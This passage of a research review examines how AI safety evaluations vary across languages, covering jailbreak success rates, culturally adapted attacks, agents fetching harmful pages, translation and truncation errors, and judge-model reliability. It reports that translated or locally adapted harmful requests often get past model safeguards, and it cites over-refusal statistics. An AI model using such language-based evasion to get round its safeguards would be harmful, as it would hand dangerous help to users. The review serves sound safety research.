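Zhou and colleagues added GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral after seeing the results for the first two models. Mistral's Spanish result is still the strongest, and it is the only difference in the table that remains statistically significant after Holm's correction. Mistral refused 28 requests when the harmful content was in English but not when it was in Spanish, and 2 requests the other way round. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of requests in every combination, which left little room for a difference.

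The unsafe compliance rates for Spanish show what whole-prompt translation would have missed.

| Model | All English (%) | Only request wording in Spanish (%) | Only harmful content in Spanish (%) | Both in Spanish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek | 2.1 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 22.6 | 21.6 |

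For Gemini and Mistral, translating only the request wording barely changed the unsafe rate, while translating only the harmful content raised it about as much as translating both. One interpretation is that these models' responses depend mainly on the harmful words in a request, which the models detect better in English. But translating either part alone into Chinese raised Mistral's unsafe rate from 11.1% to about 19%.

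The two parts also differ in length. In Chinese, the harmful content averaged 14.3 characters and the request wording 6.1, so translating the harmful content put more than twice as much Chinese into the prompt. The amount of foreign text could therefore explain some of the effect, but probably not all of it, because the effect for Mistral was five times as large in Spanish as in Chinese, and the harmful content is presumably the longer part in both. Comparing requests whose two parts are equally long would help to show how much length matters. Zhou and colleagues also tried 50 harmless requests, but the estimates ranged from −8.0 to +6.0 points and were too imprecise to show whether the effect is specific to harmful content.

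### Local requests that make models less safe

Other tests suggest that local content raises risk. One is CAGE, which uses a language model to generate culturally adapted prompts. *ROK-FORTRESS* reports that CAGE's Korean-adapted prompts succeeded more often than direct translations. But in *ROK-FORTRESS*'s own tests, 11 of the 14 models had lower risk scores for Korean prompts when the setting was Korean rather than American. The results may differ because the prompts were adapted differently. CAGE generates prompts across broad categories of harm, while native speakers adapted existing attacks for *ROK-FORTRESS*.

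*TukaBench* allows a closer look because it has both original and adapted requests in English and African languages. It starts with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public English benchmark. Translators put these into seven African languages, once with their Western content kept and once after adapting them to African settings. Writers in Nigeria also produced 343 new requests. The table shows average attack success rates for nine models (Grok-3 has no isiXhosa results). The gaps were calculated before rounding.

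| Requests | English (%) | African languages (%) | Language gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | 15.3 | +9.5 |
| Adapted to African settings | 17.0 | 20.5 | +3.5 |
| Newly written | 22.5 | 20.1 | −2.3 |

*TukaBench* concludes that tests using only translation underestimate the risk in real use. The rates support this, since adapting the requests made attacks more successful in both English and the African languages. But the gap between English and the African languages is largest for the original requests. It shrinks by almost two-thirds after adaptation and reverses for the new requests. A likely reason is that JailbreakBench's English requests were in the models' training data, which would make the English rate of 5.8% unusually low.

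Adaptation changed more than the setting, though. A request for a guide to cheating in online exams became a question about the tactics schools use to cheat in two Ugandan exams, which a journalist might well ask. Models may have answered more of the adapted requests because the requests sounded less harmful. The researchers also removed new requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused, apparently before translation, which biases the set towards requests that succeed in English. Across 16 models, 20.1% of answers in the African languages were off-target, against 6.1% in English, so weak comprehension may be hiding part of the risk.

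For *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) created separate attacks for ten countries, each in one of the country's languages. The South Korean set includes fraud involving *jeonse*, a large deposit that tenants pay in place of monthly rent. Averaged over ten leading models, the attack success rate was 34.5% for the United States, the lowest of the ten countries, 52.8% for South Korea and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 30.4% for the United States and 61.8% for South Korea. Grok-4.20's rates were 3.1% and 38.9%, although other Grok models had been least safe in English on MultiJail.

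Because each country has only one language, these results cannot separate language from setting, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. The requests also differ, so some countries' requests may be milder than others'. But the comparison removes one advantage that English had in *ROK-FORTRESS*, because an attacker model refined every country's attacks in the local language using the same procedure. South Korea then came out less safe than the United States, as one would expect if the earlier Korean advantage came partly from attacks tuned to English.

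### Agents that fetch web pages

In a single agent task, the user's request, the pages the agent reads and the answer it gives may each be in a different language. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, varied these three languages separately. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would directly help with the request. Each model first decided whether to fetch the page. If it chose to, it read a stored copy and answered.

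Translating only the request raised the average fetch rate from 46.9% in English to 67.4% in six other languages, and the rate rose in every model. The table gives fetch rates and the percentage of post-fetch answers that were harmful. The four lower-resource languages are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

| Models | Request language | Fetched (%) | Harmful after fetching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
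| Four small open models | English | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| | Chinese and Hindi | 75.6 | 58.4 |
| | Lower-resource | 92.1 | 52.7 |
| Two larger open models | English | 33.1 | 56.0 |
| | Chinese and Hindi | 41.0 | 64.2 |
| | Lower-resource | 39.9 | 62.8 |
| Four closed models | English | 39.1 | 46.5 |
| | Chinese and Hindi | 43.7 | 67.2 |
| | Lower-resource | 70.9 | 60.7 |

In the closed models, the fetch rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, while the rate for harmless requests stayed near 95% in both languages. The English system prompt, which included an instruction to consider safety before fetching, does not seem to be the cause, because translating it and the tool descriptions into the user's language raised the closed models' fetch rates by another 5.8 to 12.1 points.

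Harm rates are harder to compare, because a model that fetches pages more often is answering a different set of requests. Nawal and colleagues therefore also compared harm rates on only the requests for which each model had fetched pages in English. On these, the closed models' harm rate rose from 45.2% in English to between 66.0% and 83.9% in the other languages. The small models' harm rate fell, but they often failed to understand the requests. In a separate test, they could summarise the aim of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the lower-resource languages.

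Translating only the web page did not consistently increase harm. In the eight models with comparable settings, the average change was −0.9 points for the small models and −3.1 for the closed ones. The models usually still answered in English, so the researchers kept the request in English and the page translated, but told the models which language to answer in. For requests where the closed models fetched the page under both instructions, harmful answers rose from 50.3% in English to 57.4% in the page's language. The increase was 12.3 points in Chinese and Hindi but only 1.4 in Igbo and Swahili.

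Fetching a page from an address in the request takes much less skill than the multi-step tasks used by Talokar and colleagues, who found no consistent increase in unsafe behaviour in languages with less training text. Weak language ability is therefore less likely to hide a failure to refuse in the page-fetching task.

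## Errors from translation, misunderstanding and cut-off answers

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to translate seven English test sets into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, Hindi, Persian, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Turkish. GPT-5-mini was instructed to keep each request exactly as harmful as the original. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then answered the same items in each language, and Google's Gemma 3 12B judged their answers.

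The table gives the percentage of prompts refused in four languages. XSTest contains unsafe prompts and harmless ones that look similar, while WildJailbreak contains harmful requests hidden in longer texts such as role play.

| Prompts | Model | English | Hindi | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (XSTest) | Llama | 97.5 | 86.4 | 93.7 | 69.5 |
| Unsafe (XSTest) | Qwen | 81.5 | 83.9 | 83.1 | 75.1 |
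| Harmless (XSTest) | Qwen | 6.4 | 19.8 | 18.1 | 20.6 |
| Adversarial (WildJailbreak) | Llama | 28.9 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial (WildJailbreak) | Qwen | 18.9 | 58.9 | 28.9 | 24.4 |

Llama refused significantly fewer unsafe XSTest prompts than in English in nine of the 11 other languages, while its over-refusal did not change significantly in any. Qwen refused unsafe prompts about as often as in English in most languages, but its over-refusal rose significantly in all 11, to between 13.0% and 23.7%. Both models received the same translations, so translation errors alone cannot explain why Llama became less cautious and Qwen more cautious.

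### Harmful intent lost in translation

A translation that softens a harmful request can make a model look less safe on one measure and safer on another. If the translation turns a request for a threatening letter into a request for a stern one, and the model writes it, the refusal rate falls. The unsafe compliance rate tends to fall too, because a stern letter is little use as a threat.

To look for translation errors, Al Sahili and colleagues had Gemma label each version of a prompt harmful or harmless without seeing the others. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% harmless after translation, with rates from 5.2% in Russian to 8.6% in Persian. This is not the mistranslation rate, because Gemma agreed with the original dataset labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts. If its errors in two versions of a prompt were unrelated, its labels would differ for about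 20% of prompts even with perfect translations. They differed for 7.4%, so Gemma's errors could account for all of the apparent loss of harmful intent.

Gemma's accuracy was 0.3 to 3.5 points lower on the translations than on the English prompts, which Al Sahili and colleagues treat as a rough measure of how much translation changed the prompts. Given each translation beside its source, Gemma rated 99.6% as preserving the intent or mathematical content. Models used as judges tend to give lenient ratings in such comparisons, and a check by bilingual people was still under way.

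The loss of harmful intent in translation probably explains little of Llama's result in Turkish. Gemma judged 7.1% of the harmful prompts to be harmless in Turkish, but Llama's refusal rate fell by 28.0 points, compared with 6.4 for Qwen on the same prompts. StrongREJECT is a set of blunt harmful requests, almost all of which kept their harmful label after translation. On this set, the average harmfulness of Llama's answers rose from 1.5 out of 100 in English to 8.0 in Turkish, whereas softened requests should have lowered the score.

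Smaller gaps between languages are more sensitive to the choice of translator. Nawal and colleagues retranslated their harmful requests with a second model and again measured how often four closed models fetched the web page named in each request. With the new translations, the rate exceeded the English rate by 29.7 points in Igbo, down from 34.2, and by 1.0 point in Hindi, down from 4.3.

### What automatic quality scores miss

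Few research teams can hire bilingual reviewers for every language, so they often score translations automatically. In back-translation, for example, a second program translates the text back into English, and researchers compare the result with the original. This can hide an error, because the second program may turn a faulty translation back into correct English. The second program can also add errors that make a good translation look bad.

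Researchers have long disagreed about whether back-translation can measure translation quality. Critics in the 2000s pointed to its weak correlation with BLEU, a measure of overlapping words and phrases. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) counters that BLEU was a poor yardstick, and that a later comparison with human ratings found a significant positive correlation. Oksanen (2026), reviewing this research in *INVAR-Agri*, reports that back-translation scores agree well with people's ratings of whole translation systems but only weakly with their ratings of single sentences. Safety researchers usually need to accept or reject single sentences.

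Oksanen also planted errors in translated manuals for farm machinery and trained a back-translator on other manuals from the same manufacturer. After training, its translation-quality scores rose, but its back-translations no longer showed many of the errors they had shown before, especially where "must" had become "should" or "may". A back-translator that has seen a famous English safety benchmark might similarly restore a mistranslated harmful request to its familiar wording.

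Embedding similarity checks a translation without translating it back. A model converts the original and the translation into lists of numbers, called vectors, and researchers measure how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. However, sentences on the same subject score as similar even if one contradicts the other. In *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026), an English–Greek study, the widely used embedding model LaBSE scored correct translations only 0.023 higher on average than ones with a negation error. Al Sahili and colleagues also used LaBSE, and its average scores for their seven test sets ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. A fixed cut-off would therefore accept many translations with reversed meanings or reject many good ones.

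Quality estimation uses a model trained to predict a translation's quality from only the source text and the translation. *Pushing the Right Buttons* (2021) found that removing a negation or replacing a word with its opposite lowered one such model's scores about as much as rewording that kept the meaning. The model also failed to detect text left in the source language. Newer models may do better, but their scores are not comparable across languages. CometKiwi, which Al Sahili and colleagues used, gave Bengali its highest average score, although Bengali had the second-highest share of harmful prompts that Gemma classified as harmless after translation.

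### Refused translations and prompts left in English

Language models used as translators may refuse harmful text. *MultiSlav* (2025), a study of machine translation, found refusals even in an ordinary set of test sentences. GPT-3.5 returned 109 empty outputs (0.55%), on subjects such as drugs and explosives. The refusals also depended on the target language. One sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish, but translating it into Czech triggered a content filter.

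If a translator refuses the most blatantly harmful requests and the researchers drop them only from the translated set, the English set keeps requests that nearly every model refuses, and the refusal rate in the other language will look too low. Al Sahili and colleagues needed 6,820 translations from WildJailbreak and WildChat, a set of real conversations, and 978 failed. The causes included broken formatting, missing messages and possibly refusals. GPT-4o recovered 392 on the first attempt, and after later attempts only four were missing, three in Bengali and one in Polish.

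When a language model refuses to translate a prompt, its refusal can also enter the dataset in place of the translation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual filter, gives the example of a translator that refused in Swahili. An English keyword check missed the refusal, and the text entered the dataset labelled as harmless. One solution is to use conventional translation software, which usually translates harmful text without refusing. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) did this for all its unsafe examples. Another solution is to train a language model specifically for translation, which reduced refusals in *Translate, then Detect* (2025).

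Prompts left in English shrink the measured gap, which is the opposite of a selective refusal's effect. Al Sahili and colleagues found 274 such prompts, 1.2% of the pairs they checked, and excluded them from the comparisons. Of these, 179 were in XSTest, where they made up 3.6% of the translations. If these 179 had been spread evenly across languages and left in the test, they would have reduced Llama's 28-point gap in Turkish by only about one point.

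### Misunderstood requests

A model can look safer because it cannot understand a prompt, even if the translation is perfect. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* tested six models on 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers judged 120 replies per model and language for harm and, separately, for whether the model had understood the prompt. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

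| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba | Harmful, Pidgin | Understood, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 13 | 1 | 8 | 28 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 11 | 8 | 46 | 50 |
| Aya 101 | 60 | 25 | 28 | 48 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 | 41 | 72 | 23 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 6 | 92 | 12 | 98 |

Qwen3 hardly understands Yoruba, where it has a reversed gap of 12 points. In Pidgin, which it understands well, it has a positive gap of 15 points. Its low Yoruba rate is therefore poor evidence of good safeguards. Gemini understood nearly everything in Yoruba, so its small reversed gap there needs another explanation. It refused less often in Yoruba than in English (55% against 69%), so its Yoruba answers may have been less useful.

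The comprehension labels are imperfect. According to them, GPT-4o mini understood only 50% of the English prompts, and it refused 47% of them. The annotators may have marked many of its short refusals as failures to understand. If so, measured comprehension would be lowest where a model refuses most.

In the page-fetching experiment, Nawal and colleagues compared requests that small models understood with requests they did not, excluding requests for copyrighted text. When the models understood a request in a lower-resource language, 71.0% of their answers were harmful, against 67.9% for the same requests in English. When they did not understand it, 53.7% were harmful, against 63.8% in English. An automated audit of the small models' non-harmful answers classed 70.1% as refusals in English but only 23.3% in Lao, where most of the rest were unusable. No person checked the audit's labels, but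 its results agree with the comprehension test.

Al Sahili and colleagues also interpret the rise in refusals on WildJailbreak as a loss of competence at following long role-play framings in other languages, not as a gain in safety. In Bengali, the refusal rate rose from 28.9% to 56.7% for Llama and from 18.9% to 60.0% for Qwen. They doubt that weak translations caused this, because Gemma rated 99.7% of the translated prompts as preserving the intent. They also note that the average harmfulness score of answers that were not refusals fell outside English, from 73 to 51 for Llama and from 73 to 55 for Qwen.

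This is plausible, since a model that loses track of the role play may respond to the harmful request inside it. In Bengali, Llama refused fewer of the direct unsafe prompts than in English (80.6% against 97.5%), so general caution does not explain the rise in its refusals of adversarial prompts. But the rise does not follow Llama's general ability in each language. In French, its maths accuracy was within four points of English, but its refusals of adversarial prompts rose by 13.3 points. In Turkish, its maths accuracy fell from 44.0% to 28.3%, and it refused fewer adversarial prompts than in English.

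Translation may instead have weakened the attack's wording without changing its intent, as *ROK-FORTRESS* suggests for Korean. Gemma's intent rating would not show this. Qwen's greater caution with harmless prompts probably also contributed to its rise.

### Answers cut short

Cut-off answers are another possible cause of the lower harmfulness scores on WildJailbreak. Al Sahili and colleagues limited answers to safety prompts to 768 tokens, and many languages need more tokens than English to express the same content. In *Mind the Cap*, Goyal and Ray (2026) found that parallel sentences took 2.19 times as many tokens in Thai as in English for Llama-3.1-8B, so 768 tokens of Thai hold about as much as 350 of English.

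Refusals usually come in the first sentence, so a length limit affects them much less than it affects the details of a harmful answer. Al Sahili and colleagues consider Llama's higher harmfulness scores on direct requests conservative, because truncation should have lowered them. But truncation may have produced part of the apparent improvement in Qwen's StrongREJECT score, which fell from 6.5 in English to 1.4 in Bengali.

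Goyal and Ray show that the effect can be large in maths. With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 6.2% of problems in Thai. Raising the limit to 652, to allow for the extra tokens Thai needs, added 38.9 percentage points. The same proportional increase from a limit of 1,024 added only 0.15 points, because nearly all the correct answers had already appeared within 1,024 tokens.

Token limits can also cut off answers in languages that use the Latin alphabet. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), most models had a limit of 1,000 tokens, and 69% of the answers that ended without final punctuation were in Norwegian.

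A generous token limit mostly cuts off answers stuck in repetition. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of bias in how models treat requests to shift power, allowed 5,000 tokens. The limit cut off 0.14% of English answers and 5.37% of Swahili ones, but the Swahili figure falls to 0.86% without the two models cut off most often. *PowerBench* describes the effect on its results as minimal because only 0.44% of all answers were cut off. The effect may be larger in Swahili, where judges classed 56% of the cut-off answers to power-shifting requests as refusals, against 17% of the others. If answers to those requests were cut off as often as Swahili answers overall, this raised the refusal rate by about two percentage points.

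### Requests that drop out of the comparison

Keeping only requests that translate well can reduce translation errors, but the remaining requests may differ from the original set. Zhou and colleagues started with 300 harmful requests, could agree on how to divide 245 of them into parts, and kept 190 after automatic checks of all nine language combinations. The final set included none of the 45 requests for copyrighted text and only three of the 20 about chemical and biological harms. Most of the other 17 were dropped because the checking model returned no verdict. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about how language affects models' responses to requests for chemical or biological weapons.

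The checker may also reject good translations. In a pilot for *HaloGuard 1.0*, a model rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations of harmful prompts that manual review had confirmed were accurate. Using such a checker would leave an unrepresentative sample in Amharic and a nearly complete one in French. Human review can change the sample too. Under the guidelines of *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, problematic translations were redone or removed from the test.

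Keeping only requests the model understands creates another problem, because the language affects which requests it understands. In an invented example, a model is equally safe in English and Swahili whenever it understands a request.

| Requests | Total | Unsafe answers in English | Understood in Swahili | Unsafe answers among those understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Technical | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
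| All | 100 | 11 | 60 | 3 |

The unsafe rate is 11% for all the English requests and 5% for the Swahili requests the model understood, which looks like a reversed gap of six points. Comparing the same 60 requests in both languages removes the gap, but the result covers only a fifth of the technical requests. Two models would also be tested on different requests, because they would not understand the same ones.

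Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of check on Gemini 2.5 Flash by comparing only requests whose content the model could restate. With this restriction, the difference in refusals between translating the request wording and translating the harmful content fell from 5.3 to 4.6 points in Spanish and rose from 5.3 to 6.0 points in Chinese. They treat these figures only as a check on the main result, because the restriction changes which requests they compare.

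Reporting results with and without a filter shows how much the filter changes them. Nawal and colleagues kept only the 202 of 296 Igbo requests that three judge models accepted as faithful translations. With this filter, the increase in the fetch rate from English to Igbo across ten models fell from 27.5 to 23.3 points. The 94 rejected requests must therefore have had an average increase of about 37 points. Poor translation may have made these requests seem less harmful, or Igbo may weaken the models' caution more on these requests even when they are translated well.

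## Errors made by judge models and human annotators

A person or a judge model decides whether each reply is harmful. Most studies use a judge model, because people who read Yoruba or Telugu and can also recognise usable harmful advice are scarce and expensive. The reported rate of harmful replies depends on the true rate, the share of harmful replies that the judge catches (its sensitivity, or TPR in the formula given earlier) and the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate, or FPR).

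Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2% in English, but 80% and 8% in Swahili. These numbers are invented. The model in the table is equally safe in both languages.

| True unsafe rate in both languages | Observed, English | Observed, Swahili | Apparent language gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 8.0% | +6.0 |
| 10% | 11.3% | 15.2% | +3.9 |
| 40% | 39.2% | 36.8% | −2.4 |
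| 70% | 67.1% | 58.4% | −8.7 |

Judge errors alone produce these gaps. The extra false alarms make Swahili look less safe when fewer than about 29% of replies are truly harmful, and the missed harmful replies make it look safer above that rate. The same judge could therefore make Swahili look less safe in tests with single requests and safer in tests with adversarial dialogues.

A judge with the same error rates in both languages still makes a real gap between them look smaller. The observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate.

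The correction described earlier recovers the true rate. For Swahili in the second row, (15.2 − 8) / (80 − 8) gives 10%. But the error rates must come from replies like those in the study, and small errors in them can greatly change the corrected rate. If people checked 100 harmless Swahili replies and found that the judge had flagged eight, the 95% Wilson interval for the false-positive rate would run from 4.1% to 15.0%. The corrected unsafe rate could then lie anywhere between 0.3% and 14.6%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly.

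Measuring the sensitivity takes more reading. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 harmful replies. If 10% of replies are harmful, people have to read about 600 in each language to find 60.

### A judge model compared with people in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singapore-led joint test by government AI institutes and offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, answered prompts about privacy, intellectual property and crime, as well as prompts meant to override their instructions. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then labelled the same replies.

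The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili, they disagreed on 5% or less. An industry brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), cites the exercise as evidence that judges differ materially from human experts in several languages.

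These percentages don't reliably measure how well the judge worked in each language. They seem to mix disagreements about harm with disagreements about refusal, since the judge and annotators agreed on acceptability 97% of the time in French. The Cantonese and Farsi tests also left out prompts that try to override instructions, which caused the most disagreement in the other languages except English.

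The Japanese team published full counts for 400 prompts about privacy, intellectual property and crime, which allow a calculation of the judge's error rates.

| Japanese replies | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable according to the judge only | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals according to people | 152 | 224 |
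| Of these, refusals according to the judge | 67 | 150 |

The judge detected 51% of one model's unacceptable replies and 37% of the other's, with no false alarms. Using it alone would have given unacceptable rates of 10.3% and 2.8% instead of 20.3% and 7.5%. It also missed 42% of the refusals. If the judge detected nearly all the unacceptable replies in English, a model that was equally safe in both languages would look at least twice as safe in Japanese.

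The annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more willing to agree with it. The finding that the judge raised no false alarms is therefore less certain than the finding that it missed some replies, because the annotators overruled the judge on those replies.

Across languages, the judge's most common mistake was to accept a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. Vij and colleagues report such replies in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, among other languages. Even if a judge accepts these replies at the same rate in every language, it will miss more harm in languages where the tested model writes more of them. For the same reason, error rates measured on one model's replies may not apply to another's.

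In Farsi, the models often gave reasons before refusing, and the judge usually detected a refusal only if it came at the start of the reply. In Kiswahili, the judge counted significantly more refusals than the annotator did. Its refusal rates would therefore be too low in Farsi and too high in Kiswahili.

Judge errors can also hide a gap between languages. In 21 of 496 Farsi cases, the model's English reply was acceptable but its Farsi reply was not, usually because a mostly safe answer included an unsafe detail. The judge accepted the replies with such details. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that in the institutes' testing, too, the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until human experts found errors in them.

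Judge models were less accurate when rating agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a later test in nine languages, in which two judge models disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages. An analysis in the full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), found that one judge was mostly too lenient about fraud but more often too strict about leaks of sensitive information. In some cases, about 5% for one judge, people rated an agent's behaviour similarly across languages but the judge reported a difference. Agents were only marginally safer in English overall, so errors of this size could create or hide an advantage that small.

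### Consistent verdicts and correct verdicts

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers instead check whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge the reference answers in five test sets covering 25 languages. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if verdicts agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. They report an average of about 0.3, although their detailed results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades.

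Kappa can be low even when a judge model's verdicts in different languages usually match, because agreement raises it little when nearly all the verdicts are the same. On questions about a text, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14, which together imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. On translations, Llama 3.3 accepted 53.6% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.15, which imply a match only about 58% of the time.

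Fu and Liu's test also did not measure false acceptances, because every answer in it was correct and a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%. None of the tasks involved safety. The study still gives reason to distrust judges in low-resource languages, where their verdicts agreed least with the ones they gave in English. Neither larger models nor models trained specifically for many languages were reliably more consistent. On the questions about a text, a majority vote of three open models reached a kappa of 0.32, above the worst member's 0.07 but below another member's 0.36.

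Making a judge more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) tested several ways of improving a multilingual judge, one of which raised accuracy on a set of exam questions from 56.2% to 58.5% but lowered consistency (kappa) from 0.55 to 0.50.

Agreement with people does not guarantee that a judge is reliable either. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested whether superficial features of a reply sway judges of safety. Judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily better at ignoring such features, and larger models were not always better. The opening warnings and late refusals in the joint test may be such features. If a model apologises or warns more in some languages than in others, a judge that relies on these signals will make different errors in each language, even if it reads all of them fluently.

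Many studies do not check their judges in the languages they test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge...* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge's output with human judgements or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Fifteen relied on a single family of judge models. Four of the 33 concerned safety or toxicity, and by the review's classification three of those did not evaluate the judge at all. The review covers one archive of language-processing research, and its search terms would have missed papers that name particular languages but are not described as multilingual.

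### How much the choice of judge matters

*ROK-FORTRESS* compared 24 judge configurations before choosing a panel for its English and Korean tests. Two people first answered 1,489 yes-or-no questions about harmful details in replies and agreed on 94.0% of them. The study then scored every possible panel of three judges against their answers.

The best panel for the original English prompts had an F1 score of 0.882, but it scored 0.754 on Korean prompts with a Korean setting. Some of this drop would have happened even if language had no effect, because the panel was the best of 2,024 and part of its English score was luck. Another panel, which included two Korean models, scored 0.855 on the Korean prompts, so accurate judging in Korean was possible. A team that chose its judges on English results alone would not have picked that panel.

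The researchers chose HyperCLOVA X, o4-mini and Kimi K2, which as a panel scored between 0.783 and 0.864 on the four versions of the prompts. All three were also among the 14 models under test, so each helped judge its own replies. The multilingual review warns that judges tend to overrate text from the same model, although a majority vote limits the influence of any one judge.

The F1 scores do not show whether the judges' errors in Korean would widen or narrow the gap between Korean and English. But on 97 tasks, human annotators also found less harm in Korean than in English for all five models checked, and the difference was significant for two. The judges are therefore unlikely to have created the gap, though they may have changed its size.

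Some judge models refuse to rate some replies. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge in the comparison, with an F1 of 0.824, but it returned verdicts for only 77.4% of the items. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost as accurate, at 0.823, and returned a verdict for every item. If a judge refuses mainly when a reply is very harmful, dropping those replies makes the tested model look safer. If it also refuses more often in English than in Korean, the missing verdicts make English look safer by comparison.

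Changing the judge can shift unsafe rates by much more than those rates differ from one another. In the pilot by Zhou and colleagues, a second judge nearly tripled the unsafe rate. The main judge labelled 152 of Gemini's replies unsafe, and the second judge gave that label to 147 of these and 266 others, so it mostly applied a lower threshold for what counts as usable help. A third judge agreed with the second in 34 of 43 disputes over English replies and 8 of 10 over Chinese ones.

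The threshold therefore seems to have differed by a similar amount in both languages, though ten Chinese replies is a very small sample. This would explain why the effect of translating the harmful part of a request into Chinese fell by less than two points. The comparison is inexact because the unsafe rates count single replies, while the effect counts a request as unsafe if either of its two replies was unsafe. In the main experiment, using the second judge changed the differences between the two ways of translating a request by at most 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues likewise found only modest changes when they switched judges in their study of 61 configurations.

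Agreement between judges is much less informative when they label very few replies unsafe. Zhou and colleagues' two judges agreed on 99.2% of GPT-5.4-mini's 2,691 replies, but one labelled 5 replies unsafe and the other 19, with only one reply in both sets. A difference between languages based on so few unsafe labels could come almost entirely from the choice of judge. The same problem affects any comparison of leading models that refuse nearly everything.

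Zhou and colleagues also had two annotators label 185 replies from the main experiment without seeing the model, the language combination or the judges' labels. The annotators agreed on the refusal label for 183 replies and on the unsafe label for 182 of the 183 on which neither was uncertain. After the researchers settled the remaining cases, the main judge matched the human labels on refusal for 182 of the 185 replies and on unsafe compliance for 178.

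The published agreement figures imply that people considered 15 of the 185 replies unsafe. The main judge caught 14 of them and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 170. Its false-positive rate was only 3.5%, but 6 of its 20 unsafe labels were wrong. The audit is careful and suggests the judge was reliable overall. However, the 15 unsafe replies were spread over four models and nine language combinations, which is too few to estimate a separate correction for each language.

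### When people disagree

Judge models are usually checked against human labels, but human annotators can also create an apparent safety gap between languages. In the joint test, each language had either annotators from a different team or only one annotator. Two near-identical replies about disabling copyright protection got different labels because the French annotator thought the detail was enough to act on and the English annotator did not. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of such mismatches between English and another language to real differences between the replies. The annotators may account for the rest, up to a fifth, which matters when safety in other languages is only slightly worse than in English.

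Written guidelines do not eliminate annotation errors. The Cantonese annotator followed them strictly and accepted a reply with details that would help someone make a fake video of a public figure, because the reply included a disclaimer, though the annotator found this rule questionable. Elsewhere in the same exercise, people rejected a reply about testing another person's DNA because its warnings did not outweigh the practical detail. The judge and annotator may have disagreed little in Cantonese partly because both accepted replies with disclaimers.

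The correct label for a reply can also depend on which country's law the annotator applies. One prompt in the Cantonese test asked about *The Waste Land*, a poem by T. S. Eliot. The annotator applied Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired, so helping with the request was no longer an offence.

Sabadin and colleagues compared individual native speakers' labels with the official labels in the hate-speech test suites they used. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless statements labelled correctly, was 99% in English, 86% in Arabic and 70% in French. The French annotators called 55% of the harmless statements hateful. The comparison favours English, because its suite kept only statements on which most annotators agreed with the official label. Even so, a filter that is as accurate as native speakers has met a much lower standard in French than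 in English.

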